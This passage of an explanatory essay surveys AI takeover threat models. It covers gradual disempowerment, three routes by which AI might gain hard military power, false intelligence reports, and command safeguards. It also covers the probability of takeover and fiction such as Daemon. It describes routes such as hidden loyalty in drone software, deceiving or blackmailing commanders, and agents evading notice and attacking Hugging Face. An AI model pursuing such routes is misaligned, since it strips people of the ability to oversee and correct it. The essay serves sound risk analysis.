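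He is right that the scenarios say little about what might slow the process down, but they do cover resistance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with AI surveillance could stop unrest before it became a threat. Christiano expects popular demands for reform, but thinks that most will be badly directed and that countries which slow down will fall behind. The disagreement is mainly about whether resistance would work. The Luddites are a poor example of success, since the power looms stayed. Resistance would have the best chance early on, while people still have the skills to manage without AI and fewer incomes depend on it. A late and violent conflict could be the crisis that sets off Christiano's correlated failure.

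### Voters, owners and regulators

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes companies that AI runs and humans own. In response to the worry about gradual disempowerment, it argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute the companies' wealth, especially to people who lose their jobs.

According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), people could keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moved elsewhere. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it loses some of its ability to exercise that judgement, until nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions.

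Owners could have the same problem. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they are influencing the world. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he supposed that people had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other workforce, and the AI system could stop them from reversing the change.

These replies are strongest for a late stage, when few people understand how anything works. Before then, regulators can impose the same limit on every company, so that none loses business to a domestic rival by complying. They could, for example, require all trading firms to check their AI's recommendations. Governments could also require hospitals and banks to keep a second supplier and to practise working without AI, which would slow the third step towards irreversible delegation. Foreign competition would remain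 a problem, and Critch expects countries with strict rules to relax them or lose importance.

### Past automation and "normal technology"

Earlier automation did not end human control. Autopilots have done much of the flying on airliners for decades, but regulators still require two pilots. The rule applies to every airline, so following it puts none at a disadvantage. Pilots' manual skills can decline without use, and regulators have urged airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand.

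Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person has to know which calculation is needed. AI might be able to do both. If so, past automation doesn't show what happens when institutions no longer need people, because they still needed people after it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread too slowly for such a change to come soon. In the future they describe in *AI as Normal Technology*, people and organisations remain in control, and more of human work consists of controlling AI. In slides on the paper, Narayanan predicts that, for labour, "everything will change yet mostly stay the same". The paper recommends making society more resilient, and warns that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters much worse.

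*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI would not be like earlier technologies just because its effects arrived gradually at first. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling it without aligning it.

Jobs overseeing AI protect people only if those who hold them understand what they are approving and can realistically refuse. A supervisor who has to approve a thousand decisions an hour can do neither. Because AI companies adopt AI much faster than ministries do, dependence could become irreversible in AI development long before it does in government.

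### Whether the word "takeover" fits

Bales would not call any of the handovers above a takeover, because AI does not seize power in them, but the result may be hard to distinguish from one. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence through competition among many systems, none of which needs to intend it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with no competitors could rationally bring about the same result, even if its goal were human welfare. People's ability to overrule the AI would interfere with its pursuit of that goal, and the goal might give it little reason to preserve that ability.

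Readers had similar trouble with Christiano's essay. One complained that the news site Vox had interpreted it as being about humans becoming irrelevant, without robot armies seizing control. Christiano agreed that his word "influence" had probably misled people, and said he had meant it to include control of the military.

Where power ends up is a better test of takeover than whether any AI intended to take it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that several parties can lose control at once. If AI-run markets and ministries drift in a direction that no person or AI chose or can change, people have lost power but nothing has taken over. It is a takeover, even if nobody planned it, when AI systems make the important decisions and people cannot remove them. Critch's companies would meet this test once their boards and governments could no longer stop them.

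The word could still mislead investigators by suggesting there is a hostile AI to find. They could inspect every system in Critch's story without finding one whose goal was to rule. They would do better to ask whether anyone could still shut the companies down. A government could, as long as its soldiers and police still took orders from people, but the consequences would be terrible.

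## Whether control of computers could become military and physical power

Even if AI agents ran a company, held its bank accounts and controlled servers in fifty countries, their takeover could still fail because soldiers could walk into a data centre and cut the power. To keep what they had gained, the agents would need physical force of their own or a way to stop people from using force against them. Gaining one of these is the last step in Cotra's chain from a hidden deployment to a takeover.

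### Steckler's three routes

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler argues that seizing hard power is far harder than hacking. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who now works at the AI policy research organization GovAI, takes the incidents of 2026 seriously but doubts that they are the early stages of a military overthrow. He argues that an AI would first have to have hard power as a goal and be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. It would then have to take some combination of three routes.

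- Taking existing weapons. In the most common version, AI takes control of drones and other systems that the armed forces built themselves and then left to AI to run.
- Building its own weapons. AI constructs automated factories, captures existing ones or persuades enough people to do the manufacturing.
- Getting forces to stand down. AI threatens, blackmails or persuades leaders, who order their troops not to fight. Or it controls something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that people consider resistance too risky.

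The first route is difficult because most military equipment has no internet connection. The United States has more than 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People guard and operate this equipment. As one company commander among hundreds, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He thinks a swarm of agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Current "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI. Someone also has to switch on the small ones and load the larger ones onto a catapult.

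AI could therefore seize a decisive arsenal only after the military had replaced much of its equipment with machines that need no crew. Militaries replace equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s. The American nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it decades later.

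The second route avoids crews and procurement offices, but it needs factories. These are large, use a lot of electricity and cannot move, so an army that discovered what they were making could bomb them. A company run by AI could make drones openly under a defence contract, but it would have to deliver them to the army. It would keep control of them only if it had hidden a loyalty to itself in their software and the army's tests had missed it.

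Slow procurement does not protect against the third route, because an order to stand down requires no new equipment. Human crews are still an obstacle, because many officers would have to accept the order and some would call a colleague to check. But soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd are more likely to obey an order to stay in barracks, since they may never learn that anything is wrong. This is probably the most realistic of the three routes for AI systems without robots or factories, though the threat or deception would have to keep working for years to give them lasting power.

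Steckler accepts that AI could overcome any single obstacle, but he argues that it would have to overcome a great many, and that the physical ones would take long enough for people to become more alert to the danger. He also worries that dramatic takeover stories will lead security officials to dismiss the whole subject, including the more immediate dangers of poorly controlled military AI.

### What armed forces have given AI so far

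In August 2026, Khursheed and Turner argued that militaries are giving AI these capabilities themselves. If they are right, AI systems would not need to seize weapons, because militaries would voluntarily connect AI to their arsenals. They would do so under the same kind of competitive pressure that makes companies depend on AI.

American policy makes it more likely that control of computers could become military power. The White House wants the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, and in January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy for an "AI-first" force. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, the Pentagon believes it must have the most capable models, such as Claude, without guardrails. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned about autonomous weapons that would choose whom to kill.

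Military use of AI is most advanced in intelligence and planning. Harvard's Belfer Center lists Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems and the American company Palantir's MetaConstellation among the AI tools that armed forces have used for precision targeting in active conflicts. Other uses include war games, maintenance forecasts and logistics. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 whose job was to draft courses of action, the alternative plans that a military staff prepares for its commander. Autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) draws on its author's experience of flight-testing collaborative combat aircraft, which are autonomous aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed fighters.

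*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, draws on interviews with experts in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. It finds that American military AI consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data. These applications greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran, but this did not bring strategic success or change how America fights. Drones still need a good deal of attention from their pilots.

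These findings favour Steckler over Khursheed and Turner for the present, but they are less reassuring about a major war. In peacetime, military culture, bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base all slow adoption. A total war with a country such as China would reduce most of these barriers at once, because reviews would speed up and commanders at every level would become willing to try new tools. Some barriers would remain, though. The United States could not mass-produce autonomous drones without replacements for Chinese components, and none exist yet.

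Fear of falling behind could have a similar effect before any war. The military analyst Paul Scharre argues in an interview with the podcast host Rodriguez that armed forces may feel forced to remove people from decisions, whether or not they want to. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre fears "flash wars", which would escalate as suddenly as a stock-market crash caused by automated trading.

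The Pentagon also sees slow procurement as a problem to fix. Steckler himself recommends that the Pentagon accept more industrial and operational risk and experiment faster, because he thinks America's military edge may depend on doing so. He would keep testing, oversight and human authority over the use of force. If the Pentagon took more risk and moved faster without keeping these safeguards, it would weaken some of the obstacles his case against a takeover depends on.

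### False reports and false orders

AI can also influence armed forces without controlling any weapons. *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026) quotes a CNN reporter's summary of an incident that the network revealed in September 2026. An AI-assisted intelligence report led the US military to try to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East, believing it carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. The AI had hallucinated, or made up, the report, which "almost started a war".

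Nobody has suggested that this AI was trying to cause a conflict. But the incident shows a weakness in the argument about offline equipment. A helicopter with no internet connection still goes where its crew believes the enemy is, and the crew gets that information from headquarters. An AI that wrote the intelligence could send the helicopter to the wrong place without hacking it. But to gain lasting power this way, it would have to deceive many people repeatedly, and each exposed falsehood would make them check the next report more carefully.

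Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses the same incident to question how reassuring it is to keep a "human in the loop". The model for that human is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to alert his superiors when a computer system reported American missiles. Petrov could doubt the report without relying on the computer, because an attack with only a handful of missiles made little sense. An officer whose satellite analysis, radar warnings and intelligence summaries all came from one AI system would have much less independent information to check a warning against.

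Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for an AI trying to gain direct control. In 2024 the United States and China jointly declared that AI should not have authority to launch them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that this was easy to agree on because no political leader would give up such an important decision or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Replacing the existing command system would also be very expensive and would provoke a public outcry. This is a good argument that leaders won't formally give AI launch authority, but it is weaker against deception, because a leader who trusts their own judgement can still make a disastrous decision based on a false warning.

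Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, looks further ahead to armies in which autonomous systems have replaced the people who pass on and carry out orders. He argues that no single hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's armed forces, because officers and soldiers use independent judgement in a few narrow circumstances. Without these people, one outside hacker, one insider planning a coup or one misaligned system at the top might be able to take control of a decisive share of the force. Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command.

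1. Integrity of command ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, for example through cryptographic authentication.
2. Containment limits how much of the force any one part of the system can reach, and avoids a weakness that all parts share.
3. Soundness of command checks the orders themselves. Several people may have to approve an attack, or systems lower down may refuse an illegal order.

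Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their own control against hackers and misaligned AI. They often resist the third because it limits what they can do. Armies may therefore be better protected against an AI takeover than against a coup by their own leaders. But a failure would be hard to contain if a country ran its planning, communications and drones on copies of one model, since the copies could all fail in the same way.

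### Who would keep the machines running

Even an AI that had defeated every army would need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, all of which people now supply. Participants in online debates about takeover disagree sharply about how long AI systems could continue without human help. Sceptics argue that robots and chips depend on such long supply chains that they would stop working within weeks or months of a general collapse. Others reply that an AI could rebuild from one solar-powered chip and a remotely operated robot able to make more robots. They add that an AI capable of a takeover would know to avoid crashing the grid it ran on.

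Electricity would usually fail first. Data centres typically keep enough fuel for one to a few days of backup power. Gas-fired power stations need a constant supply of gas by pipeline. Nuclear reactors can run for eighteen months or more between refuellings, but they need trained operators throughout.

The chips would last much longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, problems with the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, according to the company's 2024 report. If each interruption had meant one dead chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would have failed in a year. At that rate, and without repairs, half would still work after seven years. Pumps, fans and network equipment would also break down during that time, so the data centre would probably stop sooner.

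A few agents could survive with much less. Two standard servers with eight H100s each could hold a model with a trillion weights, and would draw about 20 kilowatts. If solar panels produce a fifth of their maximum output on average, the servers would need

20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 kilowatts of panels.

These would cover about 500 square metres, or two tennis courts, and the agents would also need batteries for the night. A small group could plausibly keep running for years on a remote site after the grid had failed, but it could not replace its chips and would not rule anyone.

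To grow, AI systems would need industry. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026), whose company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, describes the difficulties. Suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after twenty minutes, and chips warp during soldering. A boat from China takes three weeks and a chip plant needs three months to make a chip, however intelligent the customer is. He concludes that "you cannot take over the world with tokens". His argument is convincing about how slowly AI would build industry, but much less convincing about whether it could do so at all, since human manufacturers built the modern economy despite late deliveries and faulty parts.

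How much robotics an AI would need depends on whether it means to replace people or to rule them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers what it would take to replace them. Robots would have to build more robots, run power supplies and make chips, until their industry was comparable in size to the whole world economy. An enemy could see and attack this industry before it was complete, and the data centres would remain vulnerable to air strikes and power cuts. The essay identifies chip plants as the main difficulty and suggests the construction might take about a year. That seems optimistic, since a single advanced chip plant normally takes several years to build, even with human workers and cooperative suppliers.

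The same essay notes that AI could rule without robots if it kept people alive and under its control. Power-station crews would go to work as before, and might not know who ultimately employed them. They would still have considerable leverage, because a strike could shut down the data centres, but it would also cut power to their own homes and hospitals, which is again the problem of economic dependence. Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes centres on running more copies of the AI, but this does little to solve the maintenance problem, because even a billion copies would need a robot or a hired plumber to fix a burst pipe.

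### RAND's study of extinction

The 2025 RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* includes the maintenance problem as one of four requirements. Michael Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked whether AI could kill every human being, not whether it would try, and they did not count lesser catastrophes.

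The team examined three threats that people often regard as existential.

- Nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, even if AI launched every warhead in the world. People are too numerous and too widely scattered.
- Engineered pandemics were a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought that higher lethality was probably achievable, but AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
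- Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, however, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that it could not happen by accident. He argues that AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and carry on without human support once society began to collapse. Vermeer does not think the risk justifies stopping AI development. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most dangerous gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety.

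The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that a more intelligent AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND had thought of. It also argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which by the organisation's figures killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. Once in control, it argued, an AI could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with everyone else.

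One reader answered that this changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only extinction, and wanted an example of a method that RAND had missed. Both complaints are fair, but the reply is right that the study reveals little about takeover. An AI that ruled through existing governments would not need to aim for extinction or be able to manage without people, which are two of Vermeer's four requirements. The Dutch example partly supports Steckler, though. The bombing led to surrender because a German army was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI with no army would have to make an equally believable threat by other means.

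### A failure-mode analysis

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki examined how protections might fail. They broke a possible disaster into stages and asked what would have to go wrong at each one, without estimating probabilities. They considered three outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and the permanent loss of human influence.

They argue that AI can cause harm without a body, because software can act through networks, organisations and people as well as robots. They also argue that AI short of superintelligence could be dangerous if it has specialised abilities, is widely deployed or has access to important systems. But they insist that this does not show that current or moderately capable AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Showing that would require explaining how the harm becomes permanent despite safeguards and surviving institutions.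 Evidence that an agent can break into a server, for example, supports only one stage of such an explanation.

Their accounting also separates sudden disasters from gradual ones:

total risk = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent outcome + chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and a 5 per cent chance that such a catastrophe leads to a permanent outcome. Suppose there is a separate 2 per cent chance that people lose power gradually. The total is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 per cent, mostly from the gradual route. Steckler's obstacles mainly reduce the 0.5 per cent from catastrophe. Loyal soldiers do little to prevent a gradual loss of power if nobody orders them to intervene.

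### Many steps or many routes

People who agree on most of these facts can still reach very different conclusions about the probability of a takeover. Some think of it as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If there are five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of a takeover is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent.

Others think of it as a set of alternative routes, any one of which is enough. If there are three independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

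1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent.

Steckler reasons in the first way when he writes of the "compounding unlikelihood" of the necessary events. Joe Carlsmith reasons the same way, with explicit numbers, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which estimates the risk by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power, at an acceptable cost | 65% |
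| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5 per cent, an estimate he later raised to more than 10 per cent. He gave a 40 per cent chance to the fifth step, which covers most of the questions about armies, factories and electricity.

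Sotala reasons in the second way in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. He describes many dangerous abilities and many ways for AI to gain power, so ruling out one scenario does not remove the danger. The classic arguments that Carlsmith discusses in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* rest on a stronger premise, that many of these routes are easy.

The two methods can be combined. If each of three independent routes has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)³, or about 9 per cent. An analyst can make a chain look too improbable by splitting it into smaller steps without raising the probability of each, or make a takeover look too likely by counting slight variations of one route as separate routes.

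The largest error often comes from treating events as unrelated when they have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance of a desperate war. In wartime, armies automate hastily and each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening. In peacetime each has only a 10 per cent chance. The average for each step is still 50 per cent, but the chance of all five is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30 per cent.

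Anyone who multiplied the five averages together would have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

A common cause has the opposite effect on alternative routes. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the world's defences are weak, in which case each of the three routes has an even chance of success. If the defences are strong, every route fails. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is

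0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 17.5 per cent.

| | Independent | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps, 50% each | 3% | 30% |
| Three routes, 10% each | 27% | 17.5% |

One event can also make another less likely. If a successful attack on one army led every other country to disconnect its weapons, that early success would make the later steps harder, and the chance of all five could fall below 3 per cent. If people responded to danger on one route by neglecting the others, the chance that at least one of the three routes succeeded could rise above 27 per cent, though never above 30.

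Steckler's obstacles seem to be linked. His Carnegie paper finds that a major war would weaken most of the barriers to military AI at the same time, so multiplying the peacetime probabilities of overcoming each one would make a takeover look too unlikely. Sotala's routes are also linked, because many of them begin with misaligned agents escaping notice inside an AI company. Better monitoring there would make several routes less likely at once.

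## How Daemon and other fiction portray rule by software

*Daemon* (2006) and its sequel *Freedom™* (2010), novels by the software consultant Daniel Suarez, describe a takeover by a program that cannot think. It gets some of its power through theft and violence, and people give it the rest. The books therefore combine most of the routes to power discussed so far.

### How the Daemon gains power

In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts at set times or in response to set events. The one in the novel is triggered by the death of its author, Matthew Sobol, a wealthy designer of online games. When he dies of brain cancer at 34, the program finds the news on the internet and begins to carry out his instructions.

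The Daemon first protects itself. Booby traps kill two programmers who had helped build it without knowing its purpose, and automated defences at Sobol's mansion kill dozens of police officers and federal agents. Tens of millions of dollars move from his accounts to banks abroad. The program runs as thousands of copies on computers around the world and can rebuild itself if investigators destroy some of them. It also plants evidence that Pete Sebeck, the detective on the case, invented the whole affair as a fraud. The press and most officials believe this, and the public search largely stops.

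The program then builds up its power in several ways.

- **Recruits.** Hidden levels in Sobol's games pick out players with useful skills and personalities. The program also gets a convict out of prison and enlists a sacked television reporter to spread its version of events.
- **Companies.** It infects corporate networks. In a recorded message, Sobol tells executives that their business will carry on as before, but that the program will erase all their data if they contact the authorities.
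- **Crime.** It collects protection money from gangs and has thousands of spammers murdered.
- **Weapons.** Small machine shops turn cars and motorcycles into driverless weapons.
- **A rival economy.** Members join a private network, the darknet, and wear glasses that show digital labels over the physical world. Everyone has a rank and a public reputation score. In *Freedom™*, whole towns join and set up their own farms, workshops and power supplies.

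The sequel's villains are financiers and military contractors who want to control the Daemon. They try to exploit a flaw in its code, but Sobol had planted it as a trap. The program reveals their plot to the public and wipes out their fortunes.

### Rules in place of understanding

Mal Warwick on Books quotes a passage describing the Daemon as narrow AI, "a collection of specific rules" that looks for patterns or events. Suarez explained how this works in a 2011 interview with Frank Rieger, reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Daemon*. The program is a logic tree, a branching set of prepared instructions. It sets a task, offers a reward or makes a threat, and scans the news for signs that someone has completed it. The result determines which instruction comes next. For example, a report of an arrest could trigger a payment to a lawyer, even though the program doesn't understand what an arrest is.

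The Daemon relies on people for understanding. Followers watch and listen for the program, and those who rise in rank set tasks of their own. Millions of members vote on what has worked. Suarez says that by this stage the Daemon is no longer the system Sobol designed. In the novels, a takeover needs plenty of intelligence, but most of it is human. Sobol did the early planning before he died, and his followers do much of the rest.

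### Suarez's talk and Stray's reply

The idea for *Daemon* came from Suarez's work on company databases. He told Time in *An Interview with Daniel Suarez* that he noticed one of the algorithms he was working on gave instructions to a thousand people, and realised that well-placed bots could do a great deal without anyone noticing. He originally used a pen name so that clients would not know he was writing about hacking while working on their networks.

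Suarez (2008) presented the argument as fact in *Daemon: Bot-mediated Reality*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation. According to the foundation's summary, he said a takeover was already under way, with bots scoring mortgage applicants, connecting telephone calls and collecting road tolls. These bots were narrow AI at best, but "parasites don't need to be smart to be dangerous". He warned that automation could let a few people run society while everyone else lost the ability to make important decisions. The bots could also escape control altogether, for instance if the only person who knew the password to a company's bot died.

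Suarez proposed a new, encrypted internet that only verified humans could enter, with help from a few "tame" bots. He also wanted augmented-reality tools that would reveal bots in the physical world. His remedy for rule by bots resembles the darknet that the Daemon builds in his novels.

The journalist and computer scientist Jonathan Stray attended the talk and responded the next day in *Weak AI Will Win*. He agreed that people could lose control long before any machine became conscious. He gave the example of London, which had an estimated 500,000 privately owned surveillance cameras in 2002, far too many for people to watch. Companies also had a strong incentive to keep improving their bots, since even a tiny gain in predicting clicks was worth millions of dollars to Google. Stray thought the danger came from huge numbers of simple programs interacting in ways nobody could fully understand.

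He doubted the remedy for the same reason. Inspectors could check each bot before admitting it to the new network, but they could not predict how the bots would behave together. People would also give up control on the new network, as they had on the old one, because millions of small efficiencies add up to a great deal of power. Andrew Critch made a similar argument in 2021 about companies that automate to keep up with their rivals.

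Both men were describing delegation, which is not yet a loss of power. In 2008 a bank could still rewrite its lending software and a road authority could switch off its cameras, so "takeover" was an exaggeration. But their argument explains why people might go on delegating until such changes became very difficult, and it does not require machines to become more intelligent.

### The novels and the requirements for a takeover

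Suarez wrote before modern AI agents existed, and his program meets the requirements for a takeover in ways that they often could not.

The Daemon is a set of rules that takes up little space, so it can spread through ordinary office computers like a virus. An advanced AI model needs specialised chips, which makes it much harder to hide, but it can deal with situations that nobody prepared it for. The Daemon is as small as a narrow AI, but Sobol's foresight gives it much of the flexibility of a far larger system. OpenAI's agents showed a little of the Daemon's ability to rebuild itself when they replaced their wiped message board, but they still depended on the company's computers.

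The Daemon starts with a dead man's fortune, adds to it through extortion, and can use the companies it controls as fronts. The AI-run shops in Project Vend, by contrast, dealt in very small sums. A rich human founder would spare an AI much of the difficulty of earning money, although courts and banks might recover what the founder left behind.

**Hired people.** Like the Daemon, software now posts jobs for strangers, on sites such as RentAHuman. Checking the work is harder. Software can confirm from news reports that a company has gone bankrupt, but not that a mechanic has fitted a part properly. The Daemon leaves such judgements to other members of its network, who can lower a careless worker's reputation score.

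Members of the network obey the program because it gives them money, status and company, and because they know it may kill anyone who tries to wreck it. Hibbert (2012), in *Daemon & Freedom*, finds this plausible and disturbing. Some recruits assume with little evidence that the network shares their values, while others want a job or somewhere to belong and ignore their doubts. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2010) similarly suggests that gamers, who already work hard to earn virtual credits, might do much more for real wealth and power. Neither reviewer had experimental evidence for this.

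The Daemon has thousands of operatives, so somebody would surely talk. Suarez deals with this by having the officials who discover that the Daemon is real maintain the story that it was a hoax, partly to prevent panic and partly to protect the infected companies.

**Dependence.** Sobol's recorded message combines a threat with an offer. He tells executives that their computers may run better and that they will take market share from companies that resist. Competition would then push companies to accept, as it does MIRI's imagined investment firms. The threat alone would be weaker, because a company with good offline backups could restore its data. An executive could also report the extortion in person, away from any computer, although the Daemon has informers among disgruntled staff.

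The Daemon makes its own weapons, which is the second of Jake Steckler's routes to hard power. It divides production among many small workshops, so there is no large factory for an army to bomb. In *Freedom™*, private security forces attack the darknet town of Greeley, Iowa, and the defenders beat them with flying laser drones. The US armed forces at full strength would be much harder to defeat, since armed motorcycles are a poor match for fighter jets.

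### Foresight, reliable software and weak opponents

Rieger suggested to Suarez that Sobol would have needed supernatural powers to write and test so much software and predict so many events. Suarez replied that Sobol had used many programmers who did not know the real purpose of their work, and had tried to avoid any single point of failure. An error might ruin one operation or kill one follower without stopping the rest. He thought such a system would require only an incremental advance in technology.

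Suarez also admitted writing scenes in which the Daemon made mistakes or left a follower stuck in an endless loop. He said they were accurate but cut them because they weakened the story, so the Daemon that readers see is more reliable than he thought realistic.

Fourmilab's reviewer praises the technical detail but doubts that so many intricate, untested systems would work the first time, since even online games go through long testing before release. Hibbert calls it "completely unbelievable" that one man could manage this with at most two colleagues. He expects AI to develop gradually and in many places, so no single inventor gets far enough ahead to take over.

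A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the plan has 50 essential steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of working. The chance that all of them work is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 per cent.

If Sobol prepared three independent ways to complete each step, the chance would rise to

(1 − 0.05³)⁵⁰ ≈ 99 per cent.

Backups can therefore protect well against random faults, as Suarez argues, but much less against a mistake they all share. If Sobol had misjudged how people would react to threats, every copy of his program would have repeated the mistake, and he would not have been alive to correct it.

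The authorities also make things easier for him. They storm his mansion despite a warning, convict the wrong man and keep calling the Daemon a hoax after learning that it is real. Real investigators miss signs too. OpenAI's staff did in the summer of 2026, though they eventually traced the attack on Hugging Face to the company's own agents.

### Whose power it is

The Daemon does what Sobol wanted, so the story is as much about one man's power as about AI. While he was alive, his plan could have become a coup carried out with obedient software. After his death, nobody has authority over the program or can switch it off. If a takeover means that people cannot take power back, the Daemon's rule counts as one for most of the story, although the program has no ambitions of its own.

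The sequel presents the result partly as liberation. In a review reprinted by the P2P Foundation, the political theorist Kevin Carson reads the violence as preparation for a fairer society of self-reliant communities that could survive the collapse of global capitalism. Sobol's digital likeness argues that billions would have died in this collapse without the Daemon. In Carson's reading, the program is only a "midwife", and the human society it creates becomes more important.

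One of the Daemon's most powerful operatives, who calls himself Loki, says in *Freedom™* that the darknet is "just a reflection of the people in it". The literary scholar Christian Giguère quotes this line in *A New Hegemonic Hope* (2013). Giguère says the program gains power by motivating people whom the economy has failed, but asks whether "motivating" means guiding them along a path or seducing them into giving up their own judgement for a higher purpose.

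The plot supports both readings. When Loki massacres his enemies, other members vote down his reputation and he loses most of his powers, so members can restrain even someone the Daemon favours. But they cannot freely vote to destroy the Daemon, because it kills people who try. Sobol also leaves the question of humanity's freedom to Sebeck, a man he chose. Sebeck decides that the Daemon is not a threat, and it stays. This arrangement fits Bales's definition of domination as illegitimate power over people, however well the new towns are run.

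Suarez told Time that he wanted readers to see a terrifying villain in the first book, and then to wonder in the second whether the people already in charge were worse. He said he opposed "unanswerable concentrations of power" of any kind, and that the books were not "a how-to manual". He also thought that efficiency undermines democracy, because a system that needs fewer people to run it gives fewer people a say. Kulveit and colleagues later built much of their account of gradual disempowerment on a similar idea.

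### Dependence in "The Machine Stops"

In *The Machine Stops* (1909), the English novelist E. M. Forster imagines people living alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air and conversation. Each worker knows one part of the Machine, and nobody understands all of it. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and few object because hardly anyone wants to go.

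Then small things go wrong. The music develops strange sighs, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water begins to smell. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward their complaints, and they gradually get used to each fault. When beds stop appearing, the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Communication, light and air eventually fail, and the inhabitants die in the tunnels.

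Forster adds two details to the usual account of how people lose the ability to manage without machines. People who get used to declining quality stop treating faults as warnings, and a society that automates its repairs may be unable to fix the repair system when it fails. Airlines coped better with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 than Forster's characters do with their machine's failure, because airline staff could still work by hand.

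The literary scholar Emelie Jonsson argues that Forster's people die because they have adapted to a narrow and unreliable environment and cannot adapt again when it changes, not because adapting to technology is fatal in itself. Her reading would favour keeping alternatives over rejecting machines. But the story offers little help in judging how likely such dependence is because, as Editor Eric's *The Machine Stops* points out, Forster never explains how society reached this point or why the Machine fails. The story also ends in collapse, not takeover, because the Machine has no aims and its power over people ends when it breaks down.

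### Weapons handed over in *Colossus*

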